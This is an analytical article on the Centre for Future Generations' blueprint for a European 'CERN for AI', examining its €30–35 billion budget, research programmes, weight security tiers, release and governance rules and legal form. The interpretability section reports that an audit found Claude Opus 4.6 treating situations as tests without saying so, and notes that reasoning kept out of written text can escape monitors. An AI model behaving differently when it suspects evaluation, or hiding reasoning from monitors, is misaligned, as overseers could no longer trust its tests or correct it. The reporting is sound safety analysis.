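# Building CERN for AI: the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint for a European frontier AI institution

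## What is the blueprint, and why was it priced at €30–35 billion?

In late January 2025, five researchers at a Brussels think tank published *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a design for a new European research institution. The institution would be publicly controlled and would both fund and carry out research on trustworthy general-purpose AI, meaning AI models that can do many kinds of task and are reliable and understandable enough for people to depend on. The researchers put the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The name refers to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded together in 1954. The proposed institution resembles CERN only loosely. It borrows the idea of pooling money and people, but much of its organisational detail comes from an American defence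 research agency.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) is a think tank that advises governments on fast-moving technologies. Four of the blueprint's five authors also wrote CFG's first report on the subject in 2024, when it was called the International Center for Future Generations. Daan Juijn, the corresponding author, previously worked on the EU's AI Act at the Dutch economics ministry. Bálint Pataki had been an assistant to Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament whom the blueprint thanks for her input. Alex Petropoulos had covered AI policy as a freelance journalist, and Max Reddel leads CFG's work on advanced AI. David Janků, who studies the design of institutions, joined for the blueprint. The group knows Brussels and wrote the blueprint to persuade policymakers there. Their published biographies mention no experience of building large computing clusters, and the cost estimate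 relies heavily on trade-press and industry figures.

### The political opening

On 18 July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen published *Political Guidelines* for her second term as President of the European Commission, the EU's executive. In them she promised to propose a European AI Research Council that would "pool all of our resources" in the way CERN does. The promise was one sentence long and didn't specify a budget, a legal form, or whether the council would build AI models or help scientists use them. The Commission's chief scientific advisers leaned towards helping scientists use AI. Their chair, Nicole Grobert, welcomed the promise and asked for computing power, funding and AI training for researchers in all disciplines, according to European Interest.

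CFG wanted the first reading. In its report *CERN for AI*, published on 4 September 2024, seven weeks after the promise, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues argued for an institution able to train models that compete with the best in the world. Later that month, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki complained that earlier proposals had focused narrowly on AI in science and academia. In the report's press release, *How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s path* (2024), CFG announced a follow-up on legal form, funding and governance, which became the blueprint.

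In between, on 9 September 2024, former European Central Bank president Mario Draghi launched a report on European competitiveness that von der Leyen had requested (Centre for European Reform, 2024). Among other things, he recommended research programmes modelled on ARPA, the US agency now called DARPA, which gives a single programme director money, a deadline and wide freedom to fund outside teams. The economists Fuest, Gros and colleagues (2024) had already made a similar case in *EU Innovation Policy*, which called ARPA the gold standard and found that EU programmes rarely finance disruptive innovation and that their decisions are still very political. CFG's 2024 report had mentioned DARPA only as something to learn from, but after Draghi's report CFG made it the starting point of the design.

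### The case for building it

CFG gave three reasons: Europe's economy, its security, and the unsolved scientific problem of making AI trustworthy.

*Building CERN for AI* begins its economic argument with Draghi's observation that no EU company worth more than €100 billion was set up from scratch in the last fifty years, while all six US companies worth more than €1 trillion were. For AI in particular, the paper blames a lack of scale. Fragmented markets and cautious investors held private firms back, and governments spread public money thinly; one consortium of 16 member states was trying to train language models on less than €100 million in total. Europe's shared supercomputers held some 32,000 AI chips, mostly of an older generation, while Microsoft reportedly aimed for 1.8 million by the end of 2024. The paper calls this a roughly hundredfold gap in computing resources. The difference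 in the number of chips is 56-fold, and the rest presumably reflects Microsoft's newer chips. The paper argues that a Europe without its own models would have to accept whatever prices foreign suppliers set, and might lose access altogether.

The security argument in *Building CERN for AI* is also about dependence. If operators build AI into electricity grids and other critical infrastructure, it will matter where the models come from, much as it did with Huawei's equipment when Western countries built their 5G networks. Hostile states can also use AI for cyberattacks and disinformation, and Juijn and colleagues thought only a large, well-staffed institution could build the defences.

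The third reason, which the 2024 report calls perhaps the most significant, is that nobody knows how to make the most capable models reliably safe, and the companies building them are racing each other. One of the report's examples is OpenAI, which publicly promised computing power to its safety team and then failed to deliver it. The report acknowledges that regulation helps, but drafting of the AI Act began in 2020 and some of its duties would apply only from 2027. A model that is never offered in Europe can also still be used to attack European targets.

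Petropoulos and colleagues also used trust to explain why European firms adopt AI more slowly than American ones. They argued that firms hesitate because they lack systems they can rely on, so trustworthy European systems would speed up adoption and therefore growth. Their only evidence for the link between trust and adoption is that organisations that trust AI are 26% more likely to adopt it, according to the consulting firm Deloitte. The web text of the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* instead gives 24%, for organisations that view AI results as reliable.

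The Deloitte survey contains neither finding. Corduneanu, Winters and Horton's *Europeans are optimistic about generative AI but there is more to do* reports on 30,252 individual consumers and employees in eleven European countries, not on organisations. Of those who had used generative AI, 57% believed that it produces reliable results, compared with 33% of those who knew of it but had not used it. This gap of 24 percentage points is presumably the source of the web figure. But it compares trust in AI between users and non-users, and CFG needed to compare use of AI between people who trust it and people who don't.

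In the survey, 44% of respondents had used the tools and another 22% knew of them but had not used them. Combining those shares with the two reliability figures suggests that roughly 78% of the people who thought the results reliable were users, compared with about 56% of the others who knew the tools. So the association is real, and the relative difference of about 38% is larger than the blueprint's number.

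The link between trust and AI use is still only an association. People may use AI because they trust it, or trust it because they have used it. Corduneanu and colleagues raised something close to the second possibility when they warned of confirmation bias. In another Deloitte poll, 36% of users and 25% of nonusers wrongly believed that generative AI is always factually accurate. Deloitte's *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2024), a survey of 1,982 business leaders, provides better support because it concerns organisations and identifies lack of trust as a major barrier to large-scale adoption. But the argument also depends on firms adopting AI faster if a European public institution had built it, which the survey does not address.

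### What the money would buy

The 2024 report set out nine elements that the institution would need:

- several research paths to trustworthy AI
- competitive computing power
- world-class leadership
- agile and democratic governance
- security at more than one level
- private-sector involvement
- one hub for talent, with one to five separate hubs for computing
- partnerships with like-minded countries outside the EU
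- a system for sharing the benefits

The research strategy is the most distinctive part of the blueprint. Juijn and colleagues wanted three to ten programmes on approaches that companies such as OpenAI and Google neglect, including systems with mathematical guarantees on their behaviour. They did not want Europe to copy these companies, which had years of confidential know-how and would keep their lead in infrastructure. They also argued that companies imitate one another, so their bets succeed or fail together, and that a public institution could make bets that fail independently.

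That strategy fits poorly with the budget, which would pay for the same kind of hardware that the American companies buy, on a comparable scale. *Building CERN for AI* argues that models of many different designs improve as developers train them with more compute (computing power), so whichever neglected approach works will eventually need a great deal of it. It adds that pursuing several approaches at once takes more compute than pursuing one, and that good researchers go where the chips are. These arguments are persuasive about the long run, but less so as a reason to buy everything at the start, before any of the approaches has worked. Juijn and colleagues set the amount of compute by asking what would match the leading private companies by 2026.

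"Building CERN for AI" calls for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each with two AI chips. A footnote gives the assumptions behind the price, so anyone can redo the calculation.

| Item | Assumption | Recalculated cost | Published chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superchips | 200,000 at €65,000 each | €13.0bn | €13bn |
| Interconnect (the links between chips) | 28% on top of the chip price within racks, 15% between racks | €5.6bn | €5bn |
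| Buildings, cooling, power equipment | 470 MW at 14 million per MW | €6.6bn | €6.5bn |
| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year for three years | €4.5bn | €4.5bn |
| Energy | €0.07 per kWh, 80% utilisation, PUE of 1.25 | €0.9bn | €1.5bn |
| Other operations | flat sum over three years | €1.0bn | €1bn |
| Total (before rounding of the items) | | €31.5bn | €31.5bn |

The energy estimate depends on power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of all the electricity a data centre draws to the part that reaches the computers. With a PUE of 1.25, computers rated at 470 MW need 587.5 MW at full load. At 80% utilisation the average draw is 470 MW, or about 12.4 billion kWh over three years, which costs some €865 million at the assumed price. The published chart shows a higher energy figure, €1.5 billion, but its interconnect figure is lower by the same amount, so the total is unchanged. The €30–35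 billion range allows some room around that total. In its press release and its web summary, *CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations asks for a flat €35 billion instead of a range.

Chips, interconnect and buildings make up four-fifths of the total, so the estimate depends mainly on the number of chips and their price. The interconnect is priced as a markup on the chips, so a 10% rise in the chip price raises both and adds almost €1.9 billion. Doubling the price of electricity, a common worry about data centres in Europe, adds less than half as much.

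Juijn and colleagues insisted on putting all this hardware on one to five campuses, because the chips must exchange data constantly and at high speed during a large training run, and long distances between them make training much less efficient. Five campuses of 40,000 superchips were about the limit, since each could still train a model as large as those the leading companies were developing. They expected each member state to want a share, but they called a highly distributed investment an unacceptably inefficient use of public money. They also argued that the large investment was the conservative option, because in a market where the best product takes most of the customers, a half-sized effort might earn nothing. They included a graph on which only a big budget pays off, but they marked its numbers as illustrative, so it adds no evidence. Their fallback is more solid, since the institution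 could rent out the chips if the research failed.

All of these are 2024 prices for the chips that companies were ordering in 2024, and the target year, 2026, is almost over. The comparison was already becoming outdated before the blueprint appeared. A week earlier, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had announced Stargate, a joint venture to put $100 billion into American data centres, with more to follow. Petropoulos and colleagues replied that Stargate had yet to secure its funding, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just done well with relatively few resources. If the richest competitor need not win, there is more reason to enter the race but less reason to spend €25 billion on data centres.

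The blueprint also reused the 2024 price without recalculating it, although the design had since grown to include programmes to develop new hardware and ARPA-style grants to outside teams. The 2024 budget has no separate line for either. The figure is best read as the 2024 cost of a large computing cluster and the people to run it.

### How the authors made the blueprint

CFG spent five months on the blueprint. After the 2024 report, it asked European institutions, national governments, civil society groups and companies what was still missing, and grouped the answers under seven questions about the institution's mission, research areas, research structure, governance, membership, funding and legal basis. The blueprint does not list these conversations or explain how CFG weighed them, but it names its reviewers, who included a former head of policy research at OpenAI, a policy researcher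 at Google DeepMind and a specialist from ARIA, Britain's version of ARPA.

"Building CERN for AI" then approached the design from two directions. It worked forwards from the literature on how research institutions succeed or fail, a field known as metascience, and began with the ARPA model because Draghi had recommended it and it had high-level political support. That is a sensible way to write something politicians might adopt, but it means the blueprint adapts a favoured model without really testing it against the alternatives from scratch.

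"Building CERN for AI" works backwards from two requirements. The institution must have the foundations to push forward the most advanced AI responsibly, even if it does not do so at first, and it must strengthen Europe's economy and security from the first day. The paper derives ten specific conditions from these, including freedom from bureaucracy, close ties to industry, strong security and oversight that can adapt as AI changes. Much of the design tries to meet both requirements, which are in tension because research bets that will often fail are an unlikely way to produce reliable early gains.

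Petropoulos and colleagues called the blueprint a starting point and expressed confidence only in its broad outline. They noted that there is little literature on institutional design for advanced AI and that few experts specialise in it, so the proposal needed other perspectives. They published anyway because they thought Europe should not spend years commissioning policy research while it fell further behind the United States and China.

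## What would it research, and how would it handle dangerous models?

Petropoulos and colleagues gave the institution a mission to pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI and to speed up uses of AI that enrich society. They also allowed for specialised models that looked exceptionally beneficial to society, citing AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example.

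### Choosing the programmes

A programme would have to serve the mission and tackle a problem that universities and companies would probably leave alone. Its goal would also have to be so ambitious that the whole portfolio would still be worthwhile if only about 10% of programmes succeeded.

The 10% is only an example, but an institution that accepts such odds needs many programmes. In 2024 Juijn and colleagues suggested three to ten. If ten programmes each have an independent 10% chance of success, there is a 35% chance that all fail. With three programmes the chance is 73%, and it takes 22 to bring it below 10%. DARPA can accept a low chance of success for each programme because it runs many at once. The blueprint doesn't say how many programmes the European institution would run, so it is hard to tell whether it could do the same.

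The programmes would fall into four focus areas, and a single programme could belong to more than one:

- Foundational programmes would study how general-purpose models work and how to make them reliable. Examples are interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network) and designs with mathematical guarantees.
- Scaling programmes would build large models with the methods that work, or assemble large datasets such as anonymised European health records.
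- Applied programmes would turn the models into tools, for instance for cybersecurity or for running a continental power grid on renewable energy alone.
- Hardware programmes would develop chips that use less energy, and tamper-resistant features that help outsiders check how someone is using AI chips.

Some of these examples fit the third test poorly. ARIA had already put £59 million into AI with mathematical guarantees. Petropoulos and colleagues themselves noted that the health dataset overlaps with the European Health Data Space, an existing EU project.

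"Building CERN for AI" proposes reserving at least 25% of spending on compute and staff for foundational programmes, because resources might otherwise drift towards quick wins and immediate applications. The concern is reasonable for an institution that must also help the economy from its first day. Under the 2024 budget, a quarter comes to 50,000 superchips (more than one full campus) and about €1.1 billion in staff costs over three years.

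But a quarter is only an equal share for one of four areas, though the institution's first purpose is the science of trustworthiness. The blueprint does not specify who decides which programmes count as foundational, or whether the share must hold every year. Since a programme can belong to several areas, managers could also meet the target by relabelling existing work. For example, the blueprint counts better reasoning as foundational, although the leading companies pursue it anyway because it makes their models more capable.

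### The bet on interpretability

Later events are more relevant to interpretability than to the institution's other research bets. In 2024 Juijn and colleagues called its most detailed form, mechanistic interpretability, a potentially perfect fit for the institution, because further progress seemed to require large amounts of compute. Their main example came from the American AI company Anthropic, whose researchers had found a pattern inside one of their models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened the pattern, the model steered every conversation towards the bridge. Since a well-funded company was already doing this work, the argument that nobody else would do it was weak from the start.

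The case is stronger now. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced new priorities in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss what matters. The team had also found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but was having more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language.

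*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such translator, made of two copies of a language model. The first turns a snapshot of the original model's internal numbers into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers match the originals. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had treated a situation as a test without mentioning it. But the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, and Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

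Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. With two of the best-equipped teams moving away from that goal, a European programme to fully explain networks would pass the third test more easily than in January 2025. It would also seem less likely to succeed, because those teams had tried and found it hard.

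Private companies already do some interpretability research. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, proposed the working hypothesis that networks are much less tangled than researchers had thought. He reported that ordinary improvements to the design of one image model made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Others doubt that this changes much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

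Interpretability methods can also find explanations where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. A public institution would be well suited to checking whether these methods detect anything real, since it has no product to defend.

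The 25% rule would not by itself protect the long-term work, because it reserves money for a subject without setting a time horizon. Anthropic's new short-term projects would also count as foundational, so a European director under pressure for results could switch to short-term projects as Anthropic did and still comply.

### Two ways to run a programme

ARPA-style agencies fund outside teams and avoid hiring researchers full time, so that they can move money to whoever is best placed to solve the problem. A Focused Research Organization (FRO) instead employs a full-time team in one place to solve one defined problem. Petropoulos and colleagues wanted CERN for AI to use both approaches.

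"Building CERN for AI" supports the ARPA model mostly with a list of DARPA's successes, including GPS and the forerunner of the internet, and gives no matching list of failures. It acknowledged that the European versions were too new to judge. ARIA dates from 2023, and Germany's SPRIN-D gained comparable freedom only in December of that year.

The distributed programmes would spread across universities, companies and research institutes, each with a Programme Director who is good at building networks. The in-house teams would do research with results that attackers could misuse, and work that needs people together for years, such as training a large foundation model (a general model that others can adapt). Their directors would need to excel at execution. The split also helps politically, because many countries could host some of the research without breaking up the central laboratory.

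Training the largest models in-house weakens the comparison with DARPA. It takes a great deal of compute, so much of the €25 billion in data centres would probably serve the track that least resembles an ARPA agency.

### From call to release

One of the blueprint's examples is AI for cybersecurity. The institution would publish an open call or name an area in which it wants proposals. A researcher might then propose tools that find and repair weaknesses in the software of hospitals and power grids. If the application succeeded, the researcher would become a Programme Director on probation.

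The new director would spend three months working with a panel of independent experts on a detailed case for the programme, covering its strategy, resources, measures of success and checkpoints. The panel would then make a recommendation, and the institution's leadership would decide whether to approve the programme. The director would get real freedom over grants, hiring and partners only after approval. ARIA works in much the same way, with most of the scrutiny at the start so that there can be less later.

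Leadership would then choose a security tier. Attackers and defenders can both use software that finds weaknesses, so leadership would very likely put this programme in the upper tier and assign it to an in-house team with a dedicated security liaison. The team would work for five to seven years, with outside reviews at the agreed checkpoints. Towards the end, it would turn to putting the results into use through open release, licences to partner or spin-off companies or, rarely, a service that the institution runs itself.

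Systems Engineers would connect the programme with its users throughout. The blueprint borrows this role from Bell Labs, the research arm of the old American telephone monopoly. These technically trained people would follow what AI can do and what hospitals, manufacturers and small firms need, and look for matches between the two. They would also resolve standoffs between programmes, such as when researchers hesitate to design algorithms for a chip that doesn't exist while chip designers wait for proof that anyone needs it.

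Petropoulos and colleagues wanted a substantial team to connect researchers with users, and noted that DARPA spent 7–9% of its research budget on Systems Engineers in 2017. That figure is a poor guide because the article they cite is about DARPA's "systems engineering and technical assistance", which mostly means contractors who support its programme managers rather than connect researchers with users.

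The programmes' length of five to seven years is a bigger problem, because a gap that exists when a programme starts may close long before it ends. By late 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page included projects to find vulnerabilities in open-source software as a service and to prove software correct at large scale. A European cybersecurity programme could still do something different, such as focusing on systems that matter to European governments. The blueprint applies the "nobody else" test when choosing programmes, but it would make sense to repeat the test at every checkpoint.

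### Keeping the models from thieves

The security tiers come from the 2024 report, in which Juijn and colleagues took them from RAND, an American think tank. RAND sorts attackers by their resources and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by which attackers each level should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Attackers' rough budget | Place in the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
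| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | Lower tier |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort | $10,000 | Lower tier |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | $1 million | Upper tier |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | $10 million | Upper tier |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | $1 billion | Possible later addition |

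Most of the research would happen in the lower tier, where outside partners could take part. The upper tier would handle models above certain risk thresholds and sensitive defence work. It would also include a unit that collects reports from companies and governments about AI dangers, assesses them and warns the relevant authorities.

A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are the most valuable thing to protect, because anyone who copies them has the model. Juijn and colleagues expected a multi-billion-euro project to attract some attackers with budgets of $1 million and others with $10 million. Yet their immediate priority for the weights was SL3, which should stop only the $1 million attackers, so by their own forecast the weights would start out with too little protection. For personnel they specified SL4, with integrity tests for staff and a programme against insider threats.

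"Building CERN for AI" also puts interpretability research in the lower tier. That works for small models or models that are already public. But studying the inside of the most capable models requires access to their weights or internal activity, and both would be in the upper tier. Much of the institution's signature research might therefore be less open than readers would expect.

The upper tier might have to move to SL5 as the models grew more valuable. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its safety policy, it cited RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. A government-owned laboratory might get that help more easily than a company, which is one of the better practical arguments for public control.

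### Three ways to release a model

Petropoulos and colleagues proposed that the institution release models in three ways, depending on the danger. It would begin by publishing its models openly, so that startups could build on them without paying for the training. If a model were too dangerous to publish, for instance because it could help with cyberattacks or with designing a biological weapon, qualified companies could license the weights in return for funding programmes. For the most dangerous models, the institution would keep the weights and run a service that customers could send requests to.

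Open release is irreversible, so the institution has to judge a model correctly before releasing it. Licensing increases the risk of theft, because each company that receives the weights is another place they could be stolen from. The 2024 report required strict cybersecurity from governments that wanted access to upper-tier work, but the blueprint specifies no such standard for licensees.

The models with the most dangerous capabilities could also become the institution's best source of money, which would create an awkward incentive. Open models would earn it nothing directly, while the blueprint suggests that income from the in-house service could exceed the programmes' cost.

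### Deciding in advance when to tighten the rules

Two documents, both approved by the board of member countries, would govern these choices. The Safety and Security Framework would set capability thresholds and the protections a model needs once it crosses one. If a model reached a certain level in synthetic biology, for example, staff might have to monitor its use more closely and guard its weights better. The Responsible Governance Plan would do the same for the institution itself, setting in advance which developments trigger more oversight of big releases, wider security clearances or more central control, so that nobody has to invent the rules in a crisis.

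The blueprint gives no threshold values for either document and names no condition under which the institution would stop developing a model. As described, the thresholds affect how the institution guards, releases and oversees a model, but not whether it builds one.

Petropoulos and colleagues wanted the framework to follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. The Code was still a draft then, and the final version came out in 2025. Anthropic lists it among the rules by which governments have started to require frontier developers to have frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Developers are therefore already expected to have such a framework, and the European institution could set an example only through the content of its own.

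*Building CERN for AI* also proposed building on the voluntary frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's has changed a great deal since the blueprint came out in January 2025. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to halt development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The blueprint did not adopt this commitment, and Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026.

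Anthropic gave several reasons, and one bears directly on both European documents. An if-then plan works poorly when nobody can tell whether its condition has been met, and the capability levels Anthropic had set in advance turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish.

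Competition was another reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A public laboratory has no shareholders, but governments would have funded this one partly to catch up with American companies, so it could face similar pressure.

In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes safety goals that it does not treat as binding, along with regular risk reports that outside experts must review in some circumstances. Such goals can produce results. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one in October 2026, almost three months early, by developing an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards that is at least as effective as the outside participants in its bug bounty programme.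 But the company set that goal and judged the result itself, and it can change its goals when they become inconvenient.

The European design has an advantage here because managers would need the member countries' approval for the framework and presumably for any later change to it. The design still needs a rule for unclear cases. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards. CFG could write that default and a condition for stopping into both documents. The best time to agree on them is before the institution has an expensive model waiting for release.

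## Who would control the institution, who could join and who would pay?

Member countries would have the final say over both safety documents and most other major decisions. Petropoulos and colleagues wanted a board of political representatives at the top, two boards of independent experts to advise it, and a director with wide freedom to run daily business. They took this division of roles from the European Space Agency, where a council of member states sets strategy and a director general runs operations.

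### The governing bodies

| Body | Who sits on it | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Member Representative Board | One political representative per country, possibly with a seat for the European Commission | Appoints and can replace the Executive Director; sets membership terms; approves the safety documents and significant releases |
| Mission Alignment Board | Independent experts | Audits strategic matters and publishes part of the results; drafts the Responsible Governance Plan; advises on the first programmes |
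| Scaling and Deployment Board | Independent experts | Advises on scaling up programmes and releasing models; helps write the Safety and Security Framework and audits how staff apply it |
| Leadership team | Executive Director, plus directors of research, infrastructure, security and operations | Makes all internal decisions |

The Executive Director could appoint, dismiss and overrule the other four directors, but would need the top board's permission to add a layer of management. The top board would receive quarterly reports but stay out of daily business. Companies would have only an advisory role.

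Britain's ARIA, the model for much of this structure, has no board of national politicians. Petropoulos and colleagues wanted one because AI had become a political and even geopolitical matter, and they thought a board that looked neutral would invite covert influence. They also worried that governments with power over grants might favour their own industries, so they proposed keeping the board out of programme funding. That would help, but the board would also hire and fire the Executive Director, so a government unhappy about a grant could still apply pressure.

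Staff who hid information without a security reason could have their programme cancelled, and the institution would disclose what its models can do, even during training. Petropoulos and colleagues complained that many public bodies account for every small expense while nobody can explain why a large programme began. Yet they gave the top board no formal outside oversight, so strategic decisions would receive the least scrutiny, the same fault they found in other institutions.

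"Building CERN for AI" leaves the voting rules to later negotiation. Votes would depend partly on how much each country pays, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, but the blueprint gives no formula or threshold. Suppose 33 countries joined, with half the votes split equally and half in proportion to contributions. A country paying 20% of the budget would hold about 11.5% of the votes, and one paying 1% would hold about 2%. Three countries paying 20% each could together block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority.

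The Commission's possible seat would matter little under these rules. Its representative would vote only to break ties, and major decisions would need a supermajority, which a tied vote cannot reach.

### How a powerful model would be released

Suppose an in-house team finishes a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. The Director of Security and the Scaling and Deployment Board would be jointly responsible for checking it against the thresholds in the Safety and Security Framework. The expert board would then recommend open release, licensing or a service run in-house. If the release were significant, the recommendation would go to the Member Representative Board, presumably for a weighted supermajority vote. The leadership team would carry out the decision, and the expert board would later audit whether staff had followed the framework.

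The blueprint does not define "significant", so the leadership team might be able to release a model on its own by treating the decision as minor. Member countries could also overrule the experts, whose advice is not binding. The Scaling and Deployment Board would help write and enforce the rules and then audit compliance, so it would partly be checking its own work.

A supermajority rule is a safeguard because it makes it hard to release a dangerous model. It would make any other decision the countries classed as major equally hard, such as withdrawing a licence after an accident. The founders would need to decide what happens by default when a vote fails.

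The blueprint is also inconsistent about who must approve the Responsible Governance Plan, which sets out when oversight should tighten. One passage requires approval from both the top board and the Executive Director, while another gives the final decision to the board alone. If both must approve, the Executive Director could veto a plan that might restrict their own freedom.

### Who could join

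The founders would be the countries in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) plus the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Petropoulos and colleagues chose the last three for their money and their research centres in London, Zurich and Toronto. They especially admired Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, which had recruited well-known researchers quickly while the EU's AI Office struggled to.

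Full members would vote and have access to the upper security tier. Partial members would pay much less and take part only in less sensitive work, such as basic research or using models over the internet. Both would have to meet criteria that might include democracy and the rule of law. Outside universities and companies could join particular programmes under strict security rules. The institution could also exclude a company from a full-member country if it had worrying ties to an untrusted government.

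A country that wanted to join would work with an existing member as its "champion", an idea from a digital trade agreement that includes Singapore. Expansion would then need two supermajorities, one among all full members and one among the founders. At first these would be the same countries, but as others joined, the second vote would give the founders a lasting veto over expansion and other strategic changes. This would protect the original mission, but newcomers would pay for an institution whose direction they could never change without the founders' agreement.

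The institution could suspend a member's votes, restrict its access to technology or expel it for serious breaches, such as passing on technology without permission. The blueprint does not specify who would decide on these penalties. If the weighted votes applied to these decisions too, the members that pay the most would be the hardest to discipline.

### Where the money would come from

Funders would have to commit most of the initial money before work began, so that the institution could order chips and hire people. Petropoulos and colleagues expected the money to come from the EU budget, national governments and a few private partners, including data-centre operators and chip or drug companies that need secure computing. Countries that hosted a data centre might pay for it themselves.

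Less predictable income would follow. Companies could fund a programme in return for part of the intellectual property, pay to license models, or rent spare computing power. The text of the funding chapter gives no euro amount for any source, so it's hard to judge whether the funding would cover the institution's costs.

In the 2024 report, Juijn and colleagues called it unrealistic to move such a sum within the EU budget, because it roughly equalled the yearly cost of the entire European public administration. They suggested that EU countries borrow together, as they had during the pandemic, or combine public money with a large private share. A few months later, the blueprint recommended redirecting "substantial resources" from the current EU budget, without explaining the change. Its funding chapter did not mention borrowing.

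Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, has about €95 billion for seven years, or €13.6 billion a year. The new institution would need €10–12 billion a year, roughly 75–90% of Horizon Europe's annual budget.

The first €30–35 billion would not last long either. AI chips last about four years on average, according to the blueprint. At the 2024 prices, replacing the chips and the links between them every four years would cost about €4.5 billion a year. Staff, energy and other operations would bring the annual total to nearly €7 billion. The initial budget also covers only three years of salaries, while the programmes would run for five to seven, so the institution would need new money before the first ones finished. Petropoulos and colleagues recognised the need for longer funding commitments and pointed to CERN, whose members commit for at least seven years.

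### The case for a Joint Undertaking

The blueprint sets seven requirements for the institution's legal form. It should allow the institution to:

- hire and pay staff flexibly
- accept money from the Commission, member countries and companies
- develop commercial products as well as do research
- share the benefits among those who contribute
- remain under public control
- admit like-minded countries outside the EU as full members
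- start work soon after the formal proposal

CFG asked The Good Lobby, a non-profit advocacy group, to compare six models: CERN, Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community), the European Research Council, EuroHPC, the EU's research infrastructure consortia and Imec, a Belgian non-profit research centre. The Good Lobby favoured EuroHPC's model. EuroHPC, which buys and runs Europe's shared supercomputers, is a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body for research partnerships under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

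Joint Undertakings can take public and private money, support commercial work and include countries outside the EU. Petropoulos and colleagues rejected an intergovernmental organisation like CERN because it would be too slow to set up. They rejected the European Research Council because it cannot act as a legal entity or do joint research with companies. They gave no reasons for rejecting the research consortia or Imec's model.

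The Council, where national ministers sit, adopts the law that creates a Joint Undertaking, as in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation establishing the Joint Undertakings under Horizon Europe* (2021). National governments would therefore have to agree on the pay, votes and budget that CFG wants. *Building CERN for AI* wrongly names the Commission as the body that creates a Joint Undertaking, when the Commission only proposes the law.

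### What EuroHPC's record suggests

Petropoulos and colleagues praised EuroHPC for becoming operational ten months after its proposal, which is about how long the law took. The European Commission published its impact assessment in January 2018, and the regulation came into force that October, according to Agence Europe. Its replacement also took almost ten months, from September 2020 to July 2021, according to European Sources Online's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173*.

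Building a working organisation takes longer. A similar Joint Undertaking for 5G and 6G networks was set up in November 2021 but did not control its own finances until October 2023, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025).

Hiring has been EuroHPC's main difficulty. The blueprint notes that EuroHPC had only 36 staff after missing its recruitment target for 2023. A year later it had 40, and 14 of the 39 extra posts it should have filled by the end of 2023 were still vacant. CFG's institution would need 3,000 people. The EU's 11 research Joint Undertakings employed a total of 358 at the end of 2024. They have about €38.5 billion for seven years, and CFG wanted to spend almost as much in three. These bodies mostly hand out grants and buy equipment, so their record is weak evidence of whether an institution with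 the same legal form could run a very large laboratory.

Pay is a harder problem. CFG's 2024 budget assumed an average staff cost of €500,000 a year. The EU has set aside €92 million for all of EuroHPC's administration in 2021–27, or about €243,000 a year for each of its 54 posts if all are filled, and that must also cover buildings and equipment. EuroHPC's regulation applies the standard EU staff rules, so its managers can't simply drop them, although Petropoulos and colleagues wrote that EuroHPC had accepted restrictive employment conditions voluntarily. The Council could try to write different rules for a new body, but the blueprint names no Joint Undertaking that pays salaries on the scale CFG assumed.

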